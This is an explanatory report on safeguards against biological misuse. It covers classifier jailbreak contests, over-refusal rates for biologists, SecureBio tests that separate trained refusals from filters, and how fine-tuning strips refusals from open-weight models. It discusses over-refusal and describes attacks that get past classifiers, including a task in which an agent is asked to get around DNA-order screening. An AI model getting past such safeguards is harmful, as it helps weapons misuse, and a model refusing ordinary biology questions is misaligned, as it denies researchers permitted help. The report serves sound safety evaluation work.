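In 695,000 queries to the old design, testers found 13 attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found two in 226,000 queries to the new design. That is about half the rate, but with only two successes against the new design, the difference could easily be chance. The time needed to find an attack that worked on all eight questions is more suggestive. Four such attacks on the old design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one on the new design took 100 hours.

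Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so the final system works in two stages. A *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the chat model's internal states, checks all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. The system needs about one fortieth as much computing power as the single large classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not block anything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. However, experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

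An attack can also succeed but give the attacker worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the old classifiers to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Counting successful attacks doesn't measure this loss of accuracy. But the gap between the two results suggests that a determined attacker could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

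### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

Out of 100,000 requests, the original classifiers would have blocked 380 (0.38%) and the newer system 50 (0.05%). Both numbers are small because the classifiers cover weapons of mass destruction and most people never ask about anything close to that, so the blocks affect a minority of users. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and every blocked request came from that group, the original classifiers would have blocked 38% of the group's requests and the newer system 5%.

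Biologists seem to meet far more refusals than these overall rates suggest. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes repeated tests of released models with prompts written by specialists. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts rose from about 37% in October 2026 to 57% in early November. Some of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so these scores don't represent biologists' ordinary questions either.

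The jump also means that a commercial model's score describes the model as it was when tested. A provider can change the model, its instructions or its filters after release, and an outside tester can see that the answers have changed but not which of these changes caused it.

### Separating training from filters

To measure what training contributes, testers need access to the same model with its filters switched off. SecureBio had this access before the model's release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions on tasks in which an agent is asked to get around the safety screening of DNA orders.

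| Version | Biological classifiers | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | Off | 0 |
| Early version | Off | 2.1 |
| Updated version | Off | 100 |
| Versions with full production safeguards | On | 100 |

A tester with access only to the production versions would have seen perfect scores throughout and missed that the early model almost never refused by itself. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off, so the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared without affecting the protected system's score. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions a week later.

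The early model sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task. SecureBio points out that this help could still transfer to harmful inputs. The safe, partly helpful answers that some developers train for carry a similar risk.

The updated model's 100% refusal rate can't be confidently credited to new training data, because SecureBio describes the versions as sharing the same underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). OpenAI may have changed the model's instructions or some other setting. The test also measured whether the model refused these tasks, not whether it resisted persistent attempts to disguise them. Gray Swan's attacks on biological safeguards succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the production versions refused everything in SecureBio's test.

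SecureBio argues that trained refusals remain important because attackers may get past the classifiers and providers may switch the classifiers off for trusted users. How much a second layer helps depends on whether both layers fail on the same attacks. If the model answers 10% of attacks and the classifiers miss 5%, 0.5% get through both when the failures are independent. If the model answers every attack that the classifiers miss, 5% get through and the trained refusals add nothing. Training data with disguises that the classifiers often miss would therefore help more than additional attacks that they already block.

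### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, block their prompts or suspend their accounts, because these measures require control over access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute notes. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which anyone with the weights can often reverse easily. In the Qi study, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples undid most of Llama 2's refusals. The institute reports that safeguards hardly hindered its own evaluations of recent open-weight models.

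Training data therefore matters more for an open-weight model, although it protects only against attacks made through prompts, not against changes to the weights. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) suggests that the developer's priorities affect how well this protection holds. Models whose developers emphasised capability, such as Llama, had the largest gaps between their resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks, while a small Gemma model from Google had a smaller gap. This is only an inference from test results and the developers' technical reports, and the models differ in many other ways.

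A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can add its own filters, so results for the bare model may understate the safety of the service. Artificial Analysis compares bare open models with commercial services, which is realistic for an attacker choosing between them. A developer deciding whether to improve the training data or the filters would learn more from comparing versions of one model, with and without the safety training data and with and without the filters.
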